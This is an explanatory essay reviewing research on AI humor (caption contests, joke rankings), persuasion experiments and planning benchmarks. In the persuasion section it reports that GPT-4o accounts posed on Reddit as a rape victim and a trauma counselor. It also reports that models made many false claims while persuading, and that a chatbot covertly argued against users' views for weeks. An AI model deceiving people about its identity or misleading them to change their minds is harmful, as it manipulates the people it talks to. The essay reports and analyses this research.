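A model that can explain a joke may still fail to predict whether people will laugh. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a humor expert judged that over 85% of explanations by OpenAI's o1-preview captured what was funny. Yet the related model o1 picked the more popular of two captions only 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

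The popularity figures come from readers, who rate captions on the contest's website as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny". Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released more than 250 million of these ratings, covering 2.2 million captions. Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to make two tasks. The easier one pairs a top-ten caption with one ranked around 1,000th, and the harder one pairs a caption ranked in the 30s with one ranked just above 300th.

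Researchers first told models whose taste to imitate. GPT-4o scored 73.5% on the easier task both without a persona and when told to be Bob Mankoff, the former New Yorker cartoon editor who created the contest. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from other weeks of the contest. Its score rose from 67% to 82% on the easier task and from 54% to 63% on the harder one. Five experts, including Mankoff, averaged 78% on the easier task and 62% on the harder one, though their easier pairs always included the winning caption, which may have helped them.

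Training helped so much that the model's main weakness had probably been a lack of information about what readers of The New Yorker like. Nobody knows how well that training would carry over to the audience of a late-night show.

In October 2026, researchers at Koç University in Istanbul and elsewhere, working with Mankoff, published a method that also teaches a model how to analyze cartoons. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that can read images, and trained it in three stages:

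1. The model read guides to caption writing and discussions among people who do it well.
2. It studied worked examples that identify what is odd in a drawing and how a caption makes sense of it.
3. It earned rewards for choosing the right caption. When the choice was right, it could earn more for reasoning that mentioned the important details of the drawing and was well written.

Their ranking tests include the standard one from the 2023 benchmark as well as both tasks from Zhou and colleagues.

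| | Matching, five choices | Standard ranking | Top ten vs. about 1,000th | 30s vs. 300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One expert | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 21 non-experts | 53% | 66% | 55% | 52% |
| o3 | 83% | 63% | 69% | 55% |
| Qwen before training | 56% | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Qwen after training | 69% | 76% | 63% | 51% |

The trained model beat o3 on standard ranking but clearly lost to it on matching, so neither ability guarantees the other, even on the same contest. Part of o3's lead on matching may come from having seen the captions in training, since OpenAI has a partnership with The New Yorker's publisher, but Vural and colleagues have no evidence of this.

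The comparison between the model's 76% and ordinary people's 66% attracts attention. Antipov (2026), in *Смешной мем или кринж — ИИ знает лучше вас*, a Russian news story, reported it under a headline claiming that a sense of humor is no longer a human privilege, although the article is more cautious. Suppose 55% of readers prefer caption A to caption B. Someone who picks by personal taste will agree with the majority 55% of the time, and isn't wrong the rest of the time. A model that has learned the majority's taste can agree with it every time. That would make it better than people at predicting a vote, which is useful to an editor but different from finding things funny.

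Training also raised the model's scores by 20 points on standard ranking, but by only 9 on the easier crowd-ranked pairs and less than 1 on the closest pairs. If the model had mainly learned what readers find funny, its score on the crowd-ranked pairs would probably have risen more. It may partly have learned to recognize finalists, because the standard task uses captions that reached the final. GPT-4o scored 82% after training on votes, well above this model's 63% on the same kind of pair, but GPT-4o worked from corrected descriptions and did not have to interpret the drawings.

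Vural and colleagues explain their expert's 60% and 40% by saying that experts value originality while crowds like accessible jokes. That may be true of this expert, but the five experts in the earlier study agreed with the crowd much more often. The contest studies are also not fully independent of each other, because Mankoff coauthored all of them, including the 2023 benchmark.

### Predicting what one person will like

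Averaging a crowd's judgments of what is funny hides a lot of disagreement. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) used records from Cards Against Humanity, a deliberately crude party game. In the online version, a player sees an incomplete sentence and picks the funniest of ten cards to complete it. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 4,947 rounds that people had already played. They played each round twice, with the cards in a different order the second time.

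The models chose the same card as the human player in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for random guessing. Always choosing the card that is most popular overall matches the player in only 19.1% of rounds, and a program trained on human choices matched in 19.8%. Only one person played each round, so nobody knows how often two people would agree. If they would agree 20% of the time, the best model is close to human performance.

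The models agreed with each other in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than they agreed with people. Some of this agreement comes from habits unrelated to the joke rather than from a shared sense of humor. DeepSeek's model favored the third card, and Grok favored the last. Four of the five models chose cards about bodily functions and similar subjects in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people. All five chose political cards less often than people did. A simple program given each card's position and topics, but not the sentence, could predict Grok's choice 36% of the time.

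### Writing jokes

Models that explain puns well can write poor ones. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) reports that some models explain puns as well as people do, or better. When they write their own, they often use the key word twice, once in each sense, as in an example from *Who's Laughing Now?* about a sailor whose pay "was docked after he struggled to dock on time". The second "dock" spoils the joke because it leaves the reader nothing to work out.

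Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, compared nine models by having them write jokes from the same prompts, such as news headlines. An AI judge picked the funnier joke of each pair, and a formula turned the wins into ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two models' ratings. On the broader set of prompts, GPT-5 came first with 1,315 and Kimi K2 second with 1,242, so GPT-5 should win about 60% of their contests. A small model trained specifically for humor came third, ahead of much larger ones. A second AI judge put the nine models in almost the same order, disagreeing with the first on only two of the 36 pairs.

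The ranking is therefore reliable, but the formula uses only differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing, so a model could rank first without making anyone laugh. The tournament also included no jokes written by people.

Ajayi and Mitra asked three people to judge 90 pairs and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The three people reached .42, and adding the main AI judge gave .43, which Ajayi and Mitra take as support for the judge. But they calculated alpha from the names of the winning models. If nine names win equally often, the formula for alpha puts chance agreement at one pair in nine, but two raters who tossed a coin to choose between the two jokes would agree on half the pairs and score (1/2 − 1/9)/(1 − 1/9), or about .44. The exact figure depends on how evenly the wins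 were spread, but these three people may hardly have agreed at all, in which case the AI judge's similar agreement with them is little evidence in its favor.

A test that compares AI jokes with human ones must choose which humans to use. In *How Funny Is ChatGPT?* (2024), Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz compared ChatGPT 3.5 with ordinary people on short joke-writing tasks, and with professional writers using headlines from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. On average, raters found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as the human ones in both comparisons.

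Being funnier than ordinary people is a low standard, because most of them never write jokes. Matching The Onion is more impressive, but headlines are among the shortest things comedy writers produce. Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which working comedians tried language models and often found the results generic or bland. The two findings are compatible because comedians want material that other comedians don't already have, and a single line can amuse a member of the public without meeting that standard.

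### One good joke or a steady supply

Suppose 5% of a system's jokes are great. Someone who reads 100 drafts will almost certainly find at least one great joke (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 99%), but an audience that hears all 100 will also hear about 95 that aren't great. If a person picks the best draft for the audience, the joke they hear partly reflects that person's sense of humor.

A system that was good at ranking jokes could choose among its own. Suppose 5% of its jokes are great, and it writes two and picks one. If it picks a great joke over an ordinary one 82% of the time, the share of great jokes rises to about 8%. Perfect judgment would raise it only to about 10%. More drafts would help further, but the system would increasingly have to choose between good jokes, and GPT-4o's accuracy on close pairs was only 63% even after training.

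Rating jokes one at a time can also miss repetition. Ajayi and Mitra mention that models' jokes on the same prompt often share a setup and wording. A rater who sees only one of these jokes won't notice the repetition, though an audience would by the third joke.

Live comedy also requires timing, delivery and the ability to recover when a joke fails, none of which these experiments tested. Authorship is harder to hide in a live show, too. A rater who doesn't know that software wrote a joke about a divorce may imagine a divorced comedian, but an audience watching a machine can't. Blind ratings of the text don't show whether that difference makes the joke better or worse.

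### Which forecasts the evidence can settle

Some humor forecasts have already come true. AI can explain most New Yorker cartoon captions to an expert's satisfaction, and it can predict votes in the magazine's caption contest better than a typical person relying only on personal taste. If "funnier than the average person" means writing short jokes that strangers rate more highly, the evidence favors AI on that too.

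A forecast that AI will reliably pick the best of several good jokes is harder to settle, and better models may not help. Experts predicted the readers' preference in only 62% of close pairs, so readers may not agree enough for their votes to be predictable. Before setting a 90% threshold, a question writer should find out how often two large groups of voters agree.

Current evidence can't settle whether AI is as funny as professionals in general, or whether it could hold a live audience's attention. None of these experiments included a GPT-6 model or Claude Fable, and a failure by an older model is much weaker evidence about current systems than a success.

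Ana's own question falls between these cases. The results for headlines suggest that a system's fifty one-liners could match those of staff writers well before 2029, but her rules don't say who chooses the fifty. If an engineer picks them from 5,000 drafts, the test will partly measure the engineer's taste. If she requires the system's first fifty, they will compete against lines that the writers have already edited and selected. She could give both sides the same topics from that week's news, let each write 200 lines, and have each choose its own best fifty.

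## Persuasion

On October 25, 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", according to the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He predicted the order of the two events but gave no dates, and he defined neither event.

"Superhuman persuasion" alone leaves four questions open:

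- Better than whom? Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes the median person, the median professional and the best people in the world, such as Bill Clinton at discussing politics in person.
- On which topics? Most people have a firmer opinion about abortion than about planning law.
- By which outcome?
- For how long?

Researchers have used four indicators of persuasion. They can have judges rate an argument, ask readers for their opinion just after reading it, ask again weeks or months later, or record an action that takes effort or money, such as voting or donating. The results can differ. A charity's appeal might impress a judge and win over a reader who forgets it within a month and never donates.

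### Ratings of arguments

OpenAI's own test used the first of these outcomes. ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. For the *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on its o1 model, OpenAI had models write replies like those on the forum and had people rate how persuasive the replies were. It then calculated the probability that a random reply from a model would be rated more persuasive than a random human one. This probability was roughly 80% to 90% for GPT-4o and the o1 models. OpenAI defined clearly superhuman performance as above 95%.

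The test compares the model's replies with forum replies, which anyone can write. A model could beat 19 out of 20 of them and still be less persuasive than every professional. The raters also weren't the people whose minds the replies were meant to change.

Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on ChangeMyView itself, and according to Linch the accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. So the same model was below OpenAI's threshold for superhuman persuasion in one test and above it in another. The percentiles aren't strictly comparable, since one is among replies and the other is among users. The live accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counselor.

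Linch counts deception as part of persuasion and thinks it made the live test more realistic. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and calls deceiving them manipulation. Nobody knows how much of the Zurich result was persuasion under that definition.

### Opinions just after a conversation

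*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people rated their agreement with a proposition before and after a ten-minute written debate with another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent also received personal information such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of producing greater agreement than a human opponent without it (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Leaving ties aside, it was more persuasive about 64% of the time (1.81/2.81). Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, which could easily be chance.

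The original article reported that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference was no longer significant (p = .07). The opponents had no financial reason to try hard, and the experiment had no follow-up.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had a much larger sample of 76,977 British adults and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Under typical conditions, conversations averaging nine minutes moved agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Using personal information to tailor the conversations added only about 0.4 points.

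These experiments included no human persuaders, so they can't show that AI is superhuman at persuasion, but they did lead to a useful prediction. Models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that AI might therefore beat even elite human persuaders, because it can produce so much information so quickly.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders. The 1,242 participants either took a ten-question quiz or tried to steer quiz takers toward a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were promoting, which gave them a reason to try. Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. People who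 took the quiz alone got 70% right. When the persuader promoted wrong answers, accuracy fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude.

Claude's lead over people was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. Quiz takers apparently learned to distrust Claude after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. A one-question contest would therefore have made AI look more superhuman than a ten-question one. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not differ significantly from people overall, although it was compared with human results from the earlier experiment.

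The best evidence on expert persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. The first three covered ten British policy questions, which the debaters had helped choose. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
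|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

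The most persuasive people in each group could win up to £1,000, except the online workers, whose bonus was £10. In the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's.

### Why the AI wins

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, and their replies averaged 54 words. The AI replied almost instantly with 294 words. When it had to wait as long and write about as little as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect.

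The limits changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. The AI in these experiments used fewer words of extreme certainty, such as "totally", than people did. Liu and colleagues had linked Claude's success to such words, so that explanation probably doesn't apply to AI persuasion in general.

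Whether speed is a confound depends on how persuasion is defined. If it means changing someone's mind during a conversation, writing quickly is part of the ability. If it means finding better arguments, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The debaters also wrote only about 34 words a minute, much slower than people talk, so a spoken contest might be closer.

Many of the claims were false. In the 2025 experiments, telling a recent version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors may have been a side effect of making so many claims, since telling a model to make things up did not significantly increase persuasion. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the listener suspected lying (r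 = 0.05). A score based on changed opinions therefore doesn't show whether the persuader informed or misinformed people.

Persuasion also depends on whom listeners think they are talking to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which every participant talked to an AI, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. In the contest with experts, the researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human. Anyone who received 300 words in under a second could have guessed that it was an AI, and that may have helped the AI persuade them.

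Many of the opinions may also have been weakly held. Salvi and colleagues found no significant advantage for GPT-4 on the topics where opinions were strongest, even when it had personal information. But its estimated odds of persuading someone on those topics were still 64% higher, with an interval from −15% to 216%, so the experiment was too small to show that strong opinions are harder for AI to change. In the 2026 contest, 48% of people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. This shows that AI can convert opponents, but those people may not have cared much about the housing policy.

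Conspiracy theories are probably a harder case. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in them by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The experiment had no human persuaders for comparison.

### Months later, and with money at stake

Most of the AI's effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after their conversations with AI or human persuaders. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4) is small, but it is hard to explain as people telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

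Changing what people think is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. An AI asked them to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

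The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment (plausible range about −0.5 to 0.5) and 0.18 across eight in the second (about −0.6 to 0.8). With so few conditions, a moderate link is still possible. A direct comparison of strategies is more convincing. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

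The effects on opinion were largest among people who didn't already support the petition, while the effects on signing were largest among those who did. A campaign that wants to convert opponents therefore needs a different test from one that wants its supporters to turn up.

These petition experiments had no human persuaders, but the last of the four experiments with experts did. In it, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, each tried to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence.

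Linch objects that giving away part of a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary donations, because donors received the pound minutes earlier and may decide differently about a monthly payment from their own bank account. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on what people gave.

### When nobody pays people to listen

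All these experiments paid people to take part in a conversation. A campaign has to get people's attention first, so a laboratory result could have poor criterion validity for political influence even if every figure is correct. In Kane's terms, extrapolation from the laboratory to a campaign needs separate evidence.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view. A third group received no persuasion.

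The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The gap is only partly due to how rarely basic income came up. Four in ten people in the first group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation topics to create more openings. When they adjusted for this, the estimated effect on people who did encounter the arguments was 0.068. So limited reach accounts for a factor of about two, and the remaining factor of about five comes from a weaker message, perhaps because the chatbot's hidden arguments were much shorter. A more forceful chatbot might persuade people more, but users already rated this one as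 more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects in actual politics and finds hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, but Democrats beat their polls in key races by about four points. In one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied.

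The election result is poor evidence either way, because too many other things affect votes and an advertisement made with AI doesn't test how well AI persuades in conversation. The reply rate is more informative. If the 1.7% of texted voters who replied all shifted by 21 points, as much as people did after the open conversation about basic income, the campaign would gain about 0.36 points among the voters it texted.

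But "superhuman" means better than humans, and neither the reply rate nor the chatbot experiment provides a comparison with human persuaders working under the same conditions. Voters ignore texts from human volunteers too, so an AI could have very little influence on an election and still have more than a person doing the same job.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI originally listed persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk that it would track and grade from "low" to "critical". The others were cybersecurity, weapons such as biological ones, and model autonomy. OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) covers three tracked areas, which don't include persuasion. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through measures including its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and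 investigations of misuse.

Under OpenAI's new framework, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion fits some of these criteria badly, because its measured size depends heavily on the outcome and setting, and people can often change their minds back. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. The review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticizes OpenAI for leaving persuasion off even its secondary list of risks that need more research.

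The decision was about which dangers belong in the framework, so it is weak evidence about how persuasive AI is. Altman remained concerned, and said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), recorded that October, that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. Anyone who had written a forecasting question in 2024 about when OpenAI would rate a model "critical" for persuasion would have lost their indicator the next spring.

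### Has Altman's forecast come true?

| What "superhuman persuasion" could mean | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Changing more opinions on policy than ordinary people do, by text | Yes |
| Doing so against elite debaters and professional canvassers | Yes |
| Staying ahead of human persuaders for months, counting amateurs and experts together | Yes in one experiment, by 1.5 points |
| Raising more in very small donations than professionals do | Yes in one experiment |
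| Beating coached debaters at their own speed and length | No, a tie |
| Winning more votes or large donations | No adequate test |
| Persuading better by voice or in person | No adequate test |
| Changing deeply held beliefs better than people can | No adequate test |
| Beating the best persuaders in the world at what they do best | No adequate test |
| Shifting the views of a whole society, on purpose or by accident | No adequate test |

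Most laboratory studies address the first two readings, and on those AI is already superhuman. Linch nevertheless puts AI between the median person and the median professional, because he includes building relationships, mass persuasion and inventing new religions. Tadepalli calls the same models superhuman "on paper". Linch and Tadepalli agree about the experiments and differ mainly in how much they count as persuasion.

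Some of the missing tests would be expensive. To find out whether AI wins more votes than human volunteers, a campaign could randomly assign voters to receive texts from an AI, from volunteers or from nobody, and keep those who never reply in the results. If the AI's effect were the 0.36 points estimated above, the campaign would need about 300,000 voters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it against no texts. Detecting a difference between the AI and the volunteers would probably take more voters. Ballots are also secret, so the campaign would have to ask people how they voted.

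Altman also predicted that superhuman persuasion would come well before superhuman general intelligence. AI was beating expert persuaders in text by May 2026, when the last of those experiments ended. Six months later, leading models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on every task it tried, so it would be hard to call them superhuman at general intelligence. On the narrow readings, Altman had the order right. Whether persuasion came "well before" depends on when superhuman general intelligence arrives, and people would disagree about whether a one-year gap is enough. On the broadest reading, the order could still turn out wrong, because swaying a whole society may be one of the last things AI learns to do better than people.

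## Planning

Planning seems easier to test than humor or persuasion, but people use the word for at least four abilities. Suppose Ana is cooking dinner for twelve:

- **Producing a correct sequence of actions.** She writes a list of steps that works in the order she wrote it, with thawing the fish before frying it.
- **Searching among alternatives.** Before she starts, she compares frying the fish with baking it, and realizes that only baking leaves a burner free for the sauce.
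- **Revising a plan.** The oven breaks, and she finds another way to cook the fish.
- **Carrying a long project through.** At eight o'clock, twelve people have dinner in front of them.

Ana can do some of these without the others. If she copies her list from a cookbook, she has a correct sequence without having compared anything. Cotra's forecasts about a birthday party and a wedding were about completing a project, but most planning benchmarks only check a sequence.

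### One Blocksworld problem

A language model that gives good instructions for cooking fish may simply have read a lot of recipes. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) therefore builds a benchmark from problems like those used in contests between specialized planning programs. Its main example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges colored blocks on a table. The hand can hold only one block at a time. It can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can stack it only on another block with nothing on top.

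In one problem, the red block is on the blue block and the yellow block is on the orange block. The blue and orange blocks are on the table. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one.

We can solve this by working backward. The last step has to be stacking orange on red, so the hand must be holding orange, and red must have nothing on it. Red is already clear, but yellow is on top of orange and has to move. The hand can't pick up orange while it is holding yellow, so it has to put yellow down. That gives four steps:

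1. Unstack yellow from orange.
2. Put yellow on the table.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.

GPT-4 solved the problem in six steps. After putting yellow on the table, it took red off blue and put red on the table, which was unnecessary but harmless. PlanBench counted the plan as correct because it followed the rules and reached the goal.

The two extra steps would make sense if GPT-4 was following a recipe of putting every block on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom up. This recipe solves every Blocksworld problem with n blocks in at most 4(n − 1) steps, since at most n − 1 blocks have to come down and at most n − 1 have to go up, at two steps each. A program that follows it will get a perfect score for correct plans without comparing any plans. Asking for the shortest plan is a better test of search, because no known shortcut finds it quickly for every large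 problem.

GPT-4, released in 2023, was bad at Blocksworld even with such a recipe available. It produced a correct plan for 34.3% of 600 problems, and its predecessor InstructGPT-3 for 6.8%. Given a series of actions, GPT-4 correctly predicted the resulting state only 31.8% of the time. A planner that searches by simulating its actions has to predict their results, so GPT-4 probably wasn't searching that way.

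PlanBench also has a replanning test, on which GPT-4 scored 48.1%. Partway through a plan, the block in the hand unexpectedly ends up on top of another block, and the model has to make a new plan from there. The prompt reports this change, so the model doesn't have to detect it. The test is therefore closer to solving a second Blocksworld problem than to discovering partway through cooking that the oven is broken.

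### Disguised names

Even in Blocksworld, words such as "stack" and "table" could help a model trained on a lot of text about stacking things on tables. PlanBench therefore includes versions that replace the names of the objects and actions with misleading words or random strings. The rules are the same, so all the versions are equally hard for a conventional planning program. If a model does worse on the renamed versions, the original names were helping it.

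In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported results for o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems but only 52.8% of those disguised with misleading words. Critics took drops like this as evidence that language models match patterns in familiar text and don't really plan.

A model that does worse when a planning problem's words are disguised may still be planning. People would also make more mistakes if they had to remember that they can't "feast" an object until its "province" is true, though they would still be planning. The disguise makes the problem harder to keep track of, which may have little to do with planning. A score that drops to zero is much better evidence against planning than one that drops by a quarter.

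More recent models lose less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems in eight domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), and later added results for models from 2026. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, but some of the new ones have hundreds and need more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. The best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes for each problem.

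| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 depended completely on the names, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly depended on them. But Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognized the domains despite the disguised names. It consistently identified four of them from their structure, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, so it could have used what it had learned about them in training.

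But recognition doesn't seem to explain much of Gemini's score. With the disguise, it solved 97 problems instead of 104 in the four domains it recognized, and 134 instead of 141 in the four it never recognized. If it had been relying on memorized famous puzzles, it should have lost more in the domains it didn't recognize. Small differences may also be chance, since Gemini solved four more problems in the Transport domain with the disguise than without it.

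Gemini can produce long, correct plans from unfamiliar rules, but it is less clear whether it searches for them. In Blocksworld, it often used the recipe of putting every block on the table. Corrêa and colleagues found that models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats, such as making sandwiches for children, where Gemini beat Scorpion Maidu 44 to 23. Gemini lost 15 to 22 in Sokoban, where a player has to think ahead because a box pushed into a corner is stuck there for good. But it won 25 to 21 in a domain where robots paint floor tiles and can block their own way, so it isn't always worse when mistakes are permanent.

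These models are now several releases old, and their successors have probably improved on them. Conventional planners were still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, and usually needed only seconds on one processor.

### The Apple puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple led by Parshin Shojaee published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people read as proof that AI reasoning is fake. The study used four puzzles that researchers can make harder by adding pieces. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involve jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

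The team compared models that reason at length before answering with similar models that don't. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones. The team saw the failure on hard puzzles as a fundamental limit.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared the same month. According to its acknowledgments, the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing, but the paper's main objections are easy to check.

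The models had to write out every move. The Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. If a move takes about ten tokens (the pieces of words that models write), the solution for fifteen disks is over 300,000 tokens long, more than these models could write in one answer.

Occasional mistakes could also make a model's scores collapse long before it runs out of space. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and one mistake ruins the answer. It would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. The model is equally good at choosing each move in all three cases, even though a graph of its scores would seem to show a sudden loss of ability.

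Another objection is that some of the puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three people, the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs of travelers. The models got zero for failing to solve these puzzles.

The comment recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that prints the moves. This would separate knowing a method from carrying it out without error. But many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model might reproduce a correct one from memory.

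Some of the original findings survive these objections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. The Apple team suggested that the model had seen few examples of river crossings in training. These results are good evidence that the model's success depended partly on familiarity, and that it was poor at searching for a solution to a less familiar puzzle.

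The collapse on long puzzles shows only that those models couldn't write out very long solutions without error. It doesn't show a limit on language models in general. Corrêa and colleagues later found that several models could write correct plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps in an elevator domain.

### Choosing the rhyme first

None of these tests shows what happens inside a model before it answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a second line that rhymed, which it ended with "rabbit".

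A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, so it could have started the second line without planning its ending and chosen a rhyme only at the last word. According to Anthropic, the researchers expected roughly that, but they found that patterns of activity linked to possible rhymes, including "rabbit", appeared at the line break, before the model began the second line. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reported this as a challenge to the idea that language models are just sophisticated autocomplete.

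The activity alone would not show planning, because a line about a carrot might activate the "rabbit" pattern whether or not the model was going to use the word. So the researchers changed the activity at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. In both cases the earlier words in the line changed to suit the new ending. If the model had not taken the ending into account until it got there, changing the pattern at the line break should not have changed those words.

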